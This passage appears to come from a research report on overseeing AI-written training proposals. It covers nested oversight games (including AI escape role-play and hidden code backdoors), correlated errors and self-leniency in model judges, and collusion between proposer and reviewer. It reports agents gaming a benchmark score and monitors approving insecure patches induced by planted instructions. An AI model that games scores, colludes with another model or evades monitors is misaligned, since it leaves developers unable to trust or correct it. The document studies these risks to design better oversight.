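Using a more capable reviewer doesn't always fix this. On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging solutions, with a correlation above 0.9. On hard maths problems, judging accuracy levelled off at about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. Zhou and colleagues noticed that reviewers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, which works badly when they can't solve it. A reviewer of training proposals has an even harder job, because it has to predict what training will do to the model.

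Checking an answer can be almost as hard as producing one, although people often assume it is easier. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found this on two popular benchmarks when models checked answers without a reference, and smaller models were worse at it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) gives some support to the assumption. Three models checked their own solutions to difficult maths problems step by step, and the share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right. But if 70% of the steps are right, a model that approves every step also judges 70% of them correctly, so the result shows only that the models did better than approving everything.

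### Elo ratings

Chess players use a rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo to predict results between players of different strength. If one player's rating is $D$ points below the other's, the weaker player's expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{D/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With equal ratings the expected score is 50%. It falls to 36% at a gap of 100 points, 24% at 200 and about 9% at 400. Only the difference matters, and ratings are comparable only among players in the same pool.

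The formula works only if the ratings describe skill at the specific contest, so a reviewer that is 400 points behind on a general leaderboard won't necessarily catch 9% of bad proposals. Engels and colleagues therefore gave each model two ratings for each of their games, one as the Guard and one as its opponent, the Houdini. They calculated these from how often each Guard beat each Houdini, then compared them with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on which answers people prefer.

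They expected the relationship to have two plateaus. Below some level of general ability $g_1$, a model can't play the game at all, so a little more ability makes no difference. Above a higher level $g_2$, it already plays as well as anyone can. Between the two, they assumed that skill rises in a straight line:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g-g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

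Here $E$ is the rating in the game, $g$ is the general rating, and $\alpha$ is the number of points gained in the game for each point of general ability.

They first tried this on a counting game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who can reach 1, 6, 11 and 16 always wins, so a model that uses this strategy cannot improve further. The models' ratings roughly followed the predicted curve, though some weaker models' ratings did not. If reviewing training proposals has similar plateaus, a somewhat better reviewer could be a waste of money on the plateaus and very valuable between them.

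### The four oversight games

Engels and colleagues then used four games that resemble oversight more closely. The last column gives their estimate of how often oversight would succeed if the model being overseen were 400 points stronger in general ability than the first overseer.

| Game | Houdini | Guard | Effect of greater general ability | Success at a gap of 400 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two debaters on opposite sides of a question | A judge who reads the debate | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7 |
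| Mafia | One secret Mafia member | Five villagers who vote out suspects | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5 |
| Backdoor Code | The author of a program with a hidden fault | A reader who looks for the fault | Houdinis improve much faster | 10.0 |
| Wargames | An AI that tries to escape in a role-played story | A monitor that tries to stop it | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly do | 9.4 |

The percentages aren't a fair ranking of the four methods. Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest, but it is barely better than chance, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In the other games, a player acting at random almost never wins. More encouragingly, judges improved with general ability on three of the four sets of debate questions, though each set had only 20 questions.

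In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often because they produced working faults more often, and those faults were no harder to detect than those of weaker Houdinis. Zhou and colleagues found, by contrast, that stronger models' errors are harder to catch, but their models were trying to get the answer right, while the Houdinis were deliberately adding a fault. A reviewer's record on a proposer's honest mistakes may therefore be a poor guide to its performance against sabotage, and vice versa.

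The Wargames result depends heavily on another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which narrated each story and decided whether the AI had escaped. The Houdinis' flat ratings may reflect the narrator's habits as much as the players' abilities. All four games also used models instructed to play a role. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to act against its overseers might behave differently.

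Despite these limits, the games show why the gap in general capability alone isn't enough to predict whether oversight will work. Engels and colleagues recommend tasks in which the overseer has the advantage when both models are equally capable, and in which greater capability helps the overseer more than its opponent. Nobody has established whether reviewing training proposals has these properties.

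### Nested oversight

The success rates in the table are for nested oversight, Engels and colleagues' term for a chain in which each model that passes oversight goes on to oversee a stronger one. If there are $n$ steps and $p_j$ is the chance of success at step $j$, the chance that all of them succeed is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

Suppose the final model is 800 points stronger than the first reviewer, and each point of general ability is worth one point at the game to both sides. Suppose also that when the two models are equally capable, the reviewer has a 400-point advantage at the game. The Elo formula then gives these results:

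| Number of steps | Reviewer's lead at each step | Success at each step (%) | Success of the whole chain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 200 | 76 | 33 |
| 8 | 300 | 85 | 27 |

Four steps do much better than one, but eight do worse than four. If the reviewer had no advantage over a proposer of equal ability, extra steps would only reduce the chance of success, and Engels and colleagues show that it would then be best to attempt the whole gap in one step.

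Their figures for a gap of 400 points assume that developers choose the best number of steps, which would require already knowing how both skills change with ability. The models tested ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 on Chatbot Arena, a spread of only 274 points. To reach 400, Engels and colleagues extrapolated from their fitted lines and assumed that neither side would plateau. They ran the experiments in early 2025, and the strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, which is far behind current models. I would therefore treat the percentages as an illustration of the method, not as failure rates for a real system.

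If developers use four steps and each is 90% reliable, the whole chain succeeds about 66% of the time ($0.9^4$), assuming the steps succeed or fail independently.

In practice, one step's outcome could easily depend on another's. If the same weakness causes every failure, the steps might all fail together, and the chain could succeed up to 90% of the time. But a step that counts as a success might also leave the next overseer with a small, unnoticed fault. If reliability then fell from 90% to 85%, 80% and 75% over the four steps, the chain would succeed only 46% of the time. Engels and colleagues tested single steps and calculated the success rate of the whole chain, so their experiments can't show which of these cases is more realistic.

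When four reviewers read the same proposal, only one of them has to find the flaw. If each catches 90% of bad proposals and their errors are independent, all four will miss only one in 10,000. That estimate is probably much too optimistic if the reviewers tend to miss the same things. Developers should also give every reviewer the original data and settings, instead of asking a second reviewer to check the first one's summary. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves that if each judge sees only what the previous judge passes on, later judges can't have more information than earlier ones.

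### Training a strong model on weaker labels

Some researchers have used weak models to train stronger ones rather than to review their work. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on correct answers to a task, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. The larger model consistently did better than the small one, even though the labels contained the small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model may already be able to do the task, so the weak labels only need to indicate which task to do.

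They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when researchers train it on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 75%, the PGR is 0.75. EleutherAI, a research group, points out that a student that copies its teacher perfectly, including its mistakes, has a PGR of 0.

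GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks when its teacher was at about the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training objective to encourage it to be confident in its own answers. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, a task closer to judging proposals.

More recent work has found similar limits. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students trained on weak labels still tend to do worse than students trained on correct ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that when the test material differs from the training material, the student often does worse than its teacher, which makes the PGR negative. This would be a concern for training proposals, since a new proposer may suggest kinds of change that earlier ones didn't.

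When a weak model reviews a proposal, its verdict is the final result, so if it approves a bad dataset, the proposer's greater knowledge does nothing to correct the mistake. When a weak model labels training data, by contrast, the student may ignore some of its mistakes. In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) prove that a teacher's accuracy alone can't determine what its student will learn. In one of their examples, weak teachers have an average squared error of 5 in each of two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending on whether the teachers' largest errors are of a kind the student can learn. The proof covers simple linear learners, not the full training of a language model.

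A high PGR therefore isn't evidence that the weak model is a good reviewer. If a teacher that is right 60% of the time produces a student that is right 79% of the time, the teacher is still wrong in 40% of cases. Developers could use the student as the reviewer instead, but it is a strong model, so they could no longer trust it on the grounds that it is weak.

When developers train the proposer using a reviewer's verdicts as rewards, the proposer could learn to write more of whatever the reviewer overrates, as with Lin and colleagues' predictor. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies whether debate improves such rewards.

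### Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong study

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues (Anthropic, April 2026), describes nine AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.6, that looked for better ways to train a strong model on labels from a weak one. The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The models' main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

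Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as looking inside the model or changing how much weight to give each example. The agents shared their findings and code, and were free to invent new methods rather than only tune existing ones.

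The 0.97 is probably too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they used the test questions to choose between methods. They also gamed the score in ways the researchers had not predicted. In one case, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right and stopped using the teacher. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the company disqualified the cases it detected.

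A better test is whether the methods work on tasks the agents hadn't used to develop them. After some tuning of its settings, the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at coding. These results suggest that the agents found useful methods, though not ones that work equally well on all tasks.

The gains didn't clearly carry over to a production model. Wen and colleagues tried only one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, and it improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this method the agents' most effective, but the technical report calls it one of the best and gives its earlier PGR as 0.78. The trial therefore doesn't settle whether the method that reached 0.97 would have worked. The researchers suspect that their way of getting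 the model's own preferences was too simple.

Wen and colleagues report that they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent proposing them. This is encouraging, because the methods were real proposals for training a model. But the comparison doesn't measure how often the reviewers were right, and the same people had failed to foresee how the agents would game the score.

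### Measuring the gap for training proposals

To use Elo ratings for training proposals, developers would need several proposers, several reviewers and a large set of proposals whose effects they already knew. Each reviewer would judge proposals from each proposer. The developers could then calculate separate ratings for proposing and reviewing, and see how each changes with general ability. They would have to include good proposals and record false positives. They should also check whether the ratings predict results against a newer proposer, which is the prediction they most need.

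Developers would need to test each reviewer on about 200 bad proposals to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between one that catches 80% of them and one that catches 90%. They could afford this with trial runs as cheap as Chen and colleagues', but not with runs on a frontier model. For nested oversight, developers would also have to run a chain of at least two steps and compare its success rate with the rate predicted from testing each step separately.

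To apply the weak-to-strong results, developers could train a strong model on a trusted reviewer's verdicts and compare it with a copy trained on the real outcomes of trial runs. They would then test both on new proposals, ideally from a later proposer, and calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR). Even with the reviewer's weak labels, they would still need many real outcomes as ground truth.

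A student with a high PGR could still make the errors that matter most. Suppose the trusted reviewer is right about 80% of 1,000 proposals, the copy trained on real outcomes is right about all of them, and the student is right about 99%. The PGR is 0.95, but the ten proposals the student misjudges could be the only ten that would make the model dishonest. Developers would need to report a separate catch rate for each kind of harm.

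## Shared errors and self-leniency when a model reviews its own kind

Developers who worry that a weaker reviewer will miss too much could use a copy of the proposer instead. A copy has the same general capabilities as the proposer, so it can follow anything the proposer writes, and it improves whenever the proposer does. It also needs no extra training. In Anthropic's experiment on alignment failures, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 checked code that other instances of Opus 4.8 wrote.

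Developers can't assume that a copy of the proposer is honest, and it might intentionally pass a bad proposal to help the proposer. But even an honest copy can fail in two ways. It may have the same gaps in knowledge as the proposer and miss the same flaws, or it may be able to recognise a flaw but judge it leniently because the work is its own. These failures need different remedies, because hiding who wrote a proposal might make a reviewer less lenient but can't give it knowledge it lacks.

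### What shared errors cost

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of bad proposals, and developers investigate any proposal that either one flags. If the reviewers' errors are independent, both will miss only 4%. More generally, if each misses a share $m$ and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both miss is

$$m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

A correlation of 0 means that the reviewers' errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they miss exactly the same proposals. If two reviewers each miss 20% of bad proposals and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, or 12%. Out of 100 bad proposals, the first reviewer lets 20 through, and the second catches only 8 of those, compared with 16 if its errors were independent.

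The same calculation applies to a single reviewer if the proposer checks its own work before submitting it, because the honest mistakes that remain are the ones it missed. A copy of the proposer that misses 20% of flaws in general will miss 60% of these if its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the proposer's. Testing the copy on a random sample of flaws would therefore greatly overstate its ability to catch the proposer's remaining mistakes.

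Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models from seven families and found that review helped least when models checked their own answers and most when the reviewer came from another family. They measured the gain from review as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share that were right to begin with. If a model gets 60% of problems right, and 75% of the answers its reviewer accepts are right, the gain is 15 points. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family.

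Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from checking their own work. Phrases such as "let me check" already appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, and Lu and colleagues suspect that this earlier checking left little for a further check to find.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so raw agreement is a poor measure of how similar they are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore devised a measure called CAPA, which removes the agreement one would expect by chance:

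$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models give the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the probability for two unrelated models of the same accuracy. Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right. Unrelated models would give the same answer about 81% of the time. If these two agree 90% of the time, their similarity is about 0.46. Two wrong answers count as agreement only if they match. CAPA also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, which makes it more sensitive than comparing only their final choices.

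Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this was because more accurate models deserved higher scores, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

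Goel and colleagues compare this to recruiters who favour candidates like themselves. A judge can produce the same result without favouring anyone, because if it makes the same mistake as the model it is judging, it will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) describe this mechanism in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and find that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company.

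Kim and colleagues also measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. They used published results for 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. The first two rows of the table are in percentages, and the rest are in percentage points.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement if models chose wrong answers at random | 12.7 | 33.3 |
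| Average agreement | 42.3 | 60.0 |
| Added if the models come from the same company | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Added if they share a base architecture | 7.6 | no data |
| Added if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.5 |

On Helm, high accuracy mattered about six times as much as a shared developer for how similar models' mistakes were. Kim and colleagues also found that accuracy had this effect when 20 models rated how well résumés matched jobs, but the effect of a shared developer wasn't statistically significant there. Goel and colleagues found a similar trend among 130 models. They compared each model only with similarly accurate models from other developers, and the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

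This suggests that better reviewers will not also be more independent. However, these results come from multiple-choice tests, and some of the agreement may come from flaws in the tests. A badly written question can have one especially tempting wrong option. And if the official answer is wrong, the best models will agree on the right one and all be marked wrong.

Several studies from 2026 find shared errors on other tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each model matched the reference label on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. For five small open models, the correlation was 0.20.

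Wrong labels could explain a good deal of this. Suppose 4% of the pairs are mislabelled, and each judge also makes genuine mistakes on 4% of pairs, independently of the others. Each judge would appear about 92% accurate, and their errors would appear to have a correlation of 0.46, because judges who correctly assessed the same mislabelled pair would all be marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues found little change when they flipped up to 10% of the labels, but their figures are for small open models, which make so many genuine mistakes that a few wrong labels hardly matter. The real share of wrong labels may be much lower than 4%, so the 0.56 could still be about right, but I would treat it as a high estimate.

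Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked what a whole panel of such judges is worth. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Kohli's nine judges, from seven model families, had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on two others. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from that of most of 100 human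 annotators, who were often divided themselves, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

Models also share errors on tasks that have no answer key. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some correlation is expected because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, but the paper gives a typical figure of only 0.1 to 0.3 for people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a cheaper, different kind of AI judge. None of these studies used training proposals, so the correlation for those could be higher or lower.

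### Leniency towards one's own work

Language models often prefer their own answers to other models' answers, even when their own are worse. This may be favouritism, or a judge that got the question wrong may be unable to tell which answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations by taking cases where the judge's answer was worse than a rival's and replacing the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model. If the judge chooses the substitute just as often, favouritism can't be the reason.

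For example, on one set of general requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average 37.6% chance of being better, only 4.9 points more than it gave the substitutes. Across all the experiments, the judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Some favouritism remained, including 22.9 points for Gemma-2-9B on the same requests. The judges were mostly older models, such as Llama 3 and GPT-4o, so the balance may differ in newer ones.

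These judges compared finished answers, whereas a model may also have to assess work it has just done in the same conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation by showing a model the same action in different places. A language model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or its own. In the baseline, the researchers put the action in the user's turn of a new conversation. In the other versions, the action was in the model's own turn, and the model rated it either immediately or in its next turn.

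One study tested about ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, on actions that included software patches and risky uses of email. In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote patches for real software problems and then rated how likely they were to be correct. When it rated them in a new conversation, it scored a working patch higher than a broken one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when it rated the patch in the same turn it wrote it, and to 92% when it did so in the next turn. Ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones, which is the more dangerous direction because it could let broken patches through.

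The effect was larger in a test of whether to approve insecure code. The researchers placed instructions in the code files to make models write unsafe patches, then kept only the patches where this had worked. A monitor was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it was presented as the monitor's own work. The ratio alone isn't enough to tell how many unsafe patches would be approved, since a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 15% to 75% are both fivefold.

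The same models rated the same patches accurately in a new conversation, so ignorance can't explain these results. More room to reason made no consistent difference. The effect was weaker in simple question answering, and several models judged essays more harshly when the conversation presented them as the model's own work. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so nobody knows how large the effect is after hours of work on a real training proposal.

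Developers could easily overlook this leniency when testing a reviewer. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches as though they were its own, it still separated good from bad 99% of the time, so the leniency seems to depend on the model actually having written the work. A reviewer that does well on a fixed set of other models' proposals may therefore do noticeably worse on its own proposals. Khullar and colleagues point out that this leniency can look like collusion even when no model is scheming.

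### Fresh contexts and hidden authorship

The obvious remedy is to give the proposal to the reviewer in a new conversation, without the discussion that produced it. Khullar and colleagues say this largely avoids the problem. It takes a little more computation than asking a follow-up question, because the model has to process the material again.

Evidence from error-finding tasks is less clear. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of its own work, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Song scored each review on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a first review in the original session scored 27.1%, not significantly worse than the review in a new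 session. One possible reason is that asking for a list of errors leaves less room for leniency than asking for a rating.

Hiding the author's name is just as easy, though studies disagree about how much it matters. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models judge sets of story requirements that models had picked from a shared list, so writing style couldn't reveal the author. Without author labels, judges showed no preference for their own selections. Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labeling it as another author's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. In Khullar and colleagues' tests, by contrast, a statement about who wrote an insecure patch typically changed the rating by less than half a point out of ten. Labels may have had more effect on the story selections because people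 would probably disagree more about a story plan than about a security flaw. Removing labels has no downside, so developers might as well do it.

Mahbub and Feng (2025) report in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* that frontier models acting as judges can often recognise their own text without a label. Replacing a few words with synonyms made judges less likely to prefer their own answers, but the preference returned when the researchers removed differences in style more thoroughly. Paraphrasing is also a poor fit for training data because it could hide small details that affect what the model learns, though developers could still paraphrase the proposer's explanation.

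### Reviewers from other developers

To catch flaws that the proposer and its copy both fail to understand, developers need a reviewer that makes different mistakes. Starting a new conversation or hiding the proposer's name doesn't help with these flaws. Lu and colleagues' results suggest choosing a model from another family, but this may help less with frontier models. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. Lu and colleagues' models had at most 72 billion parameters, and the 2025 studies suggest that models' errors become more alike as the models get more accurate.

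A better reviewer can also look like a more independent one. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up using the same planted errors, found that one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together caught 56.7% of them, while two by Opus 4.6 caught 42.7%. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4's skill may explain much of the gain. Results also varied a lot from run to run, and the main comparison used Opus 4.6's best run.

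Combining reviewers of different strengths may be more promising. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier judges and small open ones. Suppose a strong reviewer misses 10% of bad proposals. If developers add an equally strong reviewer with a correlation of 0.56, the two together will miss about 6%. If they instead add a weak reviewer that misses 40% but has a correlation of only 0.07, the pair will miss about 5%, so the weak reviewer is slightly more useful here. It could also be an older model that the developers have better reason to trust, which would offer some protection if the strong reviewer were dishonest.

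The advantage is fragile, however. If the correlation with the weak reviewer were 0.3, the pair would miss over 8%, and adding the strong reviewer would be better. A weak reviewer may also flag many more good proposals, using up the human experts' time. And the benefit depends on developers investigating every flag instead of taking a vote. When Hossain and colleagues added five small judges to six frontier ones, the majority verdict's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, while a vote among only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3%.

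## Collusion between proposer and reviewer

A copy of the proposer can miss a flaw or judge it too leniently without intending harm. It colludes if it knowingly passes a bad proposal to serve an aim it shares with the proposer.

Collusion has three requirements. The two models must share an aim, which they may already have in common or may acquire when one offers the other something in return. They must have a way to coordinate, so that the reviewer knows which flaws to pass. Each must also have a reason to expect the other to do its part. Otherwise, a proposer that submits a deliberately flawed dataset risks being reported, and the reviewer may pass the dataset in return for a later favour it never receives.

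### Why agreement doesn't prove collusion

Suppose a copy of the proposer approves six bad datasets out of ten. That looks suspicious, but there are other possible explanations:

- Neither model recognised the flaws, so they agreed by accident.
- The developers had told both models to ignore training settings, and the flaws were in the settings.
- The proposer hid the flaws on purpose, and the reviewer honestly missed them.
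- The proposer made honest mistakes. The reviewer noticed them but kept quiet because it wanted the successor to have the resulting traits.

The last two cases involve sabotage, but only by one model. To learn more, developers could look at which flaws the reviewer passes. If it catches a flaw in other authors' datasets but passes the same flaw in the proposer's, it can evidently find it. Leniency towards its own work could still explain the difference, but a lenient reviewer would probably pass many kinds of flaw. If it is strict about everything except flaws that would give the successor one particular trait, collusion becomes much more likely. Even then, the reviewer might be acting alone, so developers would also need evidence of coordination, perhaps from the records of both models' work.

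METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found large-scale unsanctioned coordination among AI agents. This is evidence that agents can meet the second requirement, but not that a reviewer would share a proposer's aim, because the incident didn't involve one model reviewing another's training proposals.

### Principals, supervisors and agents

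Economists have studied collusion in firms and governments since the 1980s, and their theory is much more developed than anything specific to AI reviewers. Tirole (1985), *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, sets out the basic model. A principal owns a firm, an agent does the work, and a supervisor watches the agent and reports to the principal. The principal sees only the agent's output, which depends on both effort and productivity, so a highly productive agent can produce a normal amount with little effort. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of this, and the agent then has a reason to pay the supervisor to report finding nothing.

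In Tirole's model, the supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it. The principal can prevent a bribe by paying the supervisor at least as much for the evidence as the agent would pay to hide it. But this reward costs money, so the threat of collusion harms the firm even if no collusion occurs. Tirole argues that coalitions can also considerably reduce supervisors' effort and communication within an organisation. For training proposals, the developers are the principal, the proposer is the agent, the reviewer is the supervisor, and the evidence is a flaw in the proposal.

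*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds a second kind of collusion, in which the agent pays the supervisor not to look. A reviewer that accepted such a deal could truthfully report that it had found no flaw. Bac and Kucuksenel find that the principal can ignore this kind of collusion if supervision is cheap and likely to produce information. An AI reviewer clearly meets the first condition, because it can read a dataset cheaply, but it may not meet the second, because reading the data often doesn't reveal what training on it will do.

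Tirole's supervisor and agent know the same facts and can enforce their deal, so nothing prevents the bribe. Laffont and Martimort (1997), in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information*, study colluders who keep secrets from each other. Each can exaggerate how much they would lose from the deal to get a larger share, so some deals fall through even though both sides would have gained. Laffont and Martimort work out which contracts are collusion-proof, meaning that the parties gain nothing by adding a side agreement.

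Laffont and Martimort's later paper, *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (2000), is more relevant to copies of an AI system. It concerns people with positively correlated private information who report to a principal deciding on a public good, such as a park. The principal can reach an efficient decision by checking their reports against each other if they don't collude, but even the best collusion-proof scheme falls short of this when they can. Two copies that have read the same dataset also have highly correlated information, so developers can catch one of them lying by comparing their reports, but only if the other isn't colluding with it.

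### A reward that makes bribery unprofitable

*Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) models an inspector who can destroy evidence of a crime in return for a bribe. The regulator discovers a false report with probability $q$ and sacks the inspector, who loses a wage of $w$. Lying therefore costs the inspector $qw$ on average, and the inspector refuses any bribe of that amount or less. The wage rewards true reports, because an inspector who always tells the truth never loses it.

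Suppose a factory saves £6,000 by dumping waste, and an honest inspection report would cost it £10,000. The regulator discovers one false report in four. If an inspector caught lying loses £24,000, lying costs the inspector £6,000 on average. The factory would have to offer a bribe of more than £6,000, which is more than it saves by dumping, so it does better to obey the law.

Ortner and Chassang show that the regulator can achieve the same result for less money by paying inspectors different wages and not telling the factory who earns what. The table shows the factory's average gain in two cases: when every inspector has £24,000 to lose, and when only 60% do and the rest have nothing to lose.

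| What the factory does | All have £24,000 to lose | 60% have £24,000 to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the law | 0 | 0 |
| Dumps waste and offers no bribe | −£4,000 | −£4,000 |
| Dumps waste and offers £1 | −£4,000 | Just below 0 |
| Dumps waste and offers slightly over £6,000 | Just below 0 | Just below 0 |

With mixed wages, a £1 bribe works on 40% of inspectors, but the risk of offering it to one of the others cancels out the gain. The average wage falls from £24,000 to £14,400. A finer spread of wages, which Ortner and Chassang calculate exactly, would reduce the average to about £9,300.

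Mixed wages can make bribery less or more attractive, depending on how inspectors' dislike of lying varies. Real inspectors already differ in this, and the factory can't see it either. The scheme also fails if inspectors can prove to the factory what they earn, or if the regulator secretly pays everyone the low wage to save money.

Ortner and Chassang suggest that varying how closely the regulator checks each inspector may be fairer than varying wages, since an honest inspector loses nothing from extra checks. AI developers could similarly vary how often they recheck each reviewer's approvals, but they would have to tell the reviewer its rate and hide it from the proposer. If neither model knew the rate, both would act on the average rate, and the developers would gain nothing from the variation.

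The number of reports also doesn't reliably show whether a scheme is working. Suppose a reviewer flags all 20 bad proposals one month. The next month, proposers submit 40 bad ones and the reviewer colludes on 30 of them. Flags fall from 20 to 10, which could look like an improvement. Ortner and Chassang propose comparing inspectors who have different incentives but face the same behaviour from firms. If those with more to lose report more crime, the regulator should move towards their incentives, even though reports will rise at first.

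An agent can use threats instead of bribes. Chassang and Padró i Miquel study agents who threaten to retaliate against anyone who reports them, and find that the principal has to respond to reports in a way that makes it harder for an agent to infer who reported what. A proposer that helps write the next reviewer's training data would have some power to retaliate, so developers have a reason not to tell it which reviewer flagged its work.

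### Whether AI reviewers respond to rewards

These remedies assume that the supervisor wants the reward. According to Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, whether models can want anything is an open question, though some researchers think this doesn't matter if an offer changes what a model does. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* similarly proposes that a deal requires, at minimum, the model to behave better than it would have without the offer and to respond to whether people seem likely to keep their side of it.

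Developers could test the first part of this condition by having a reviewer judge the same proposals with and without offering it a reward for every flaw that proves genuine, then comparing its catch rates. They should compare false-positive rates too. Ortner and Chassang point out that if the regulator can't always detect false reports, a large enough payment for reporting crime will lead an inspector to report it whether or not it happened.

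Unlike regulators, developers can also train the reviewer by rewarding correct verdicts. This can change the reviewer's behaviour whether or not it has desires. But developers can reward only verdicts they can check. A reviewer with a hidden aim might learn to give honest verdicts in those cases and still pass flaws that nobody can confirm.

### Whether copies share aims

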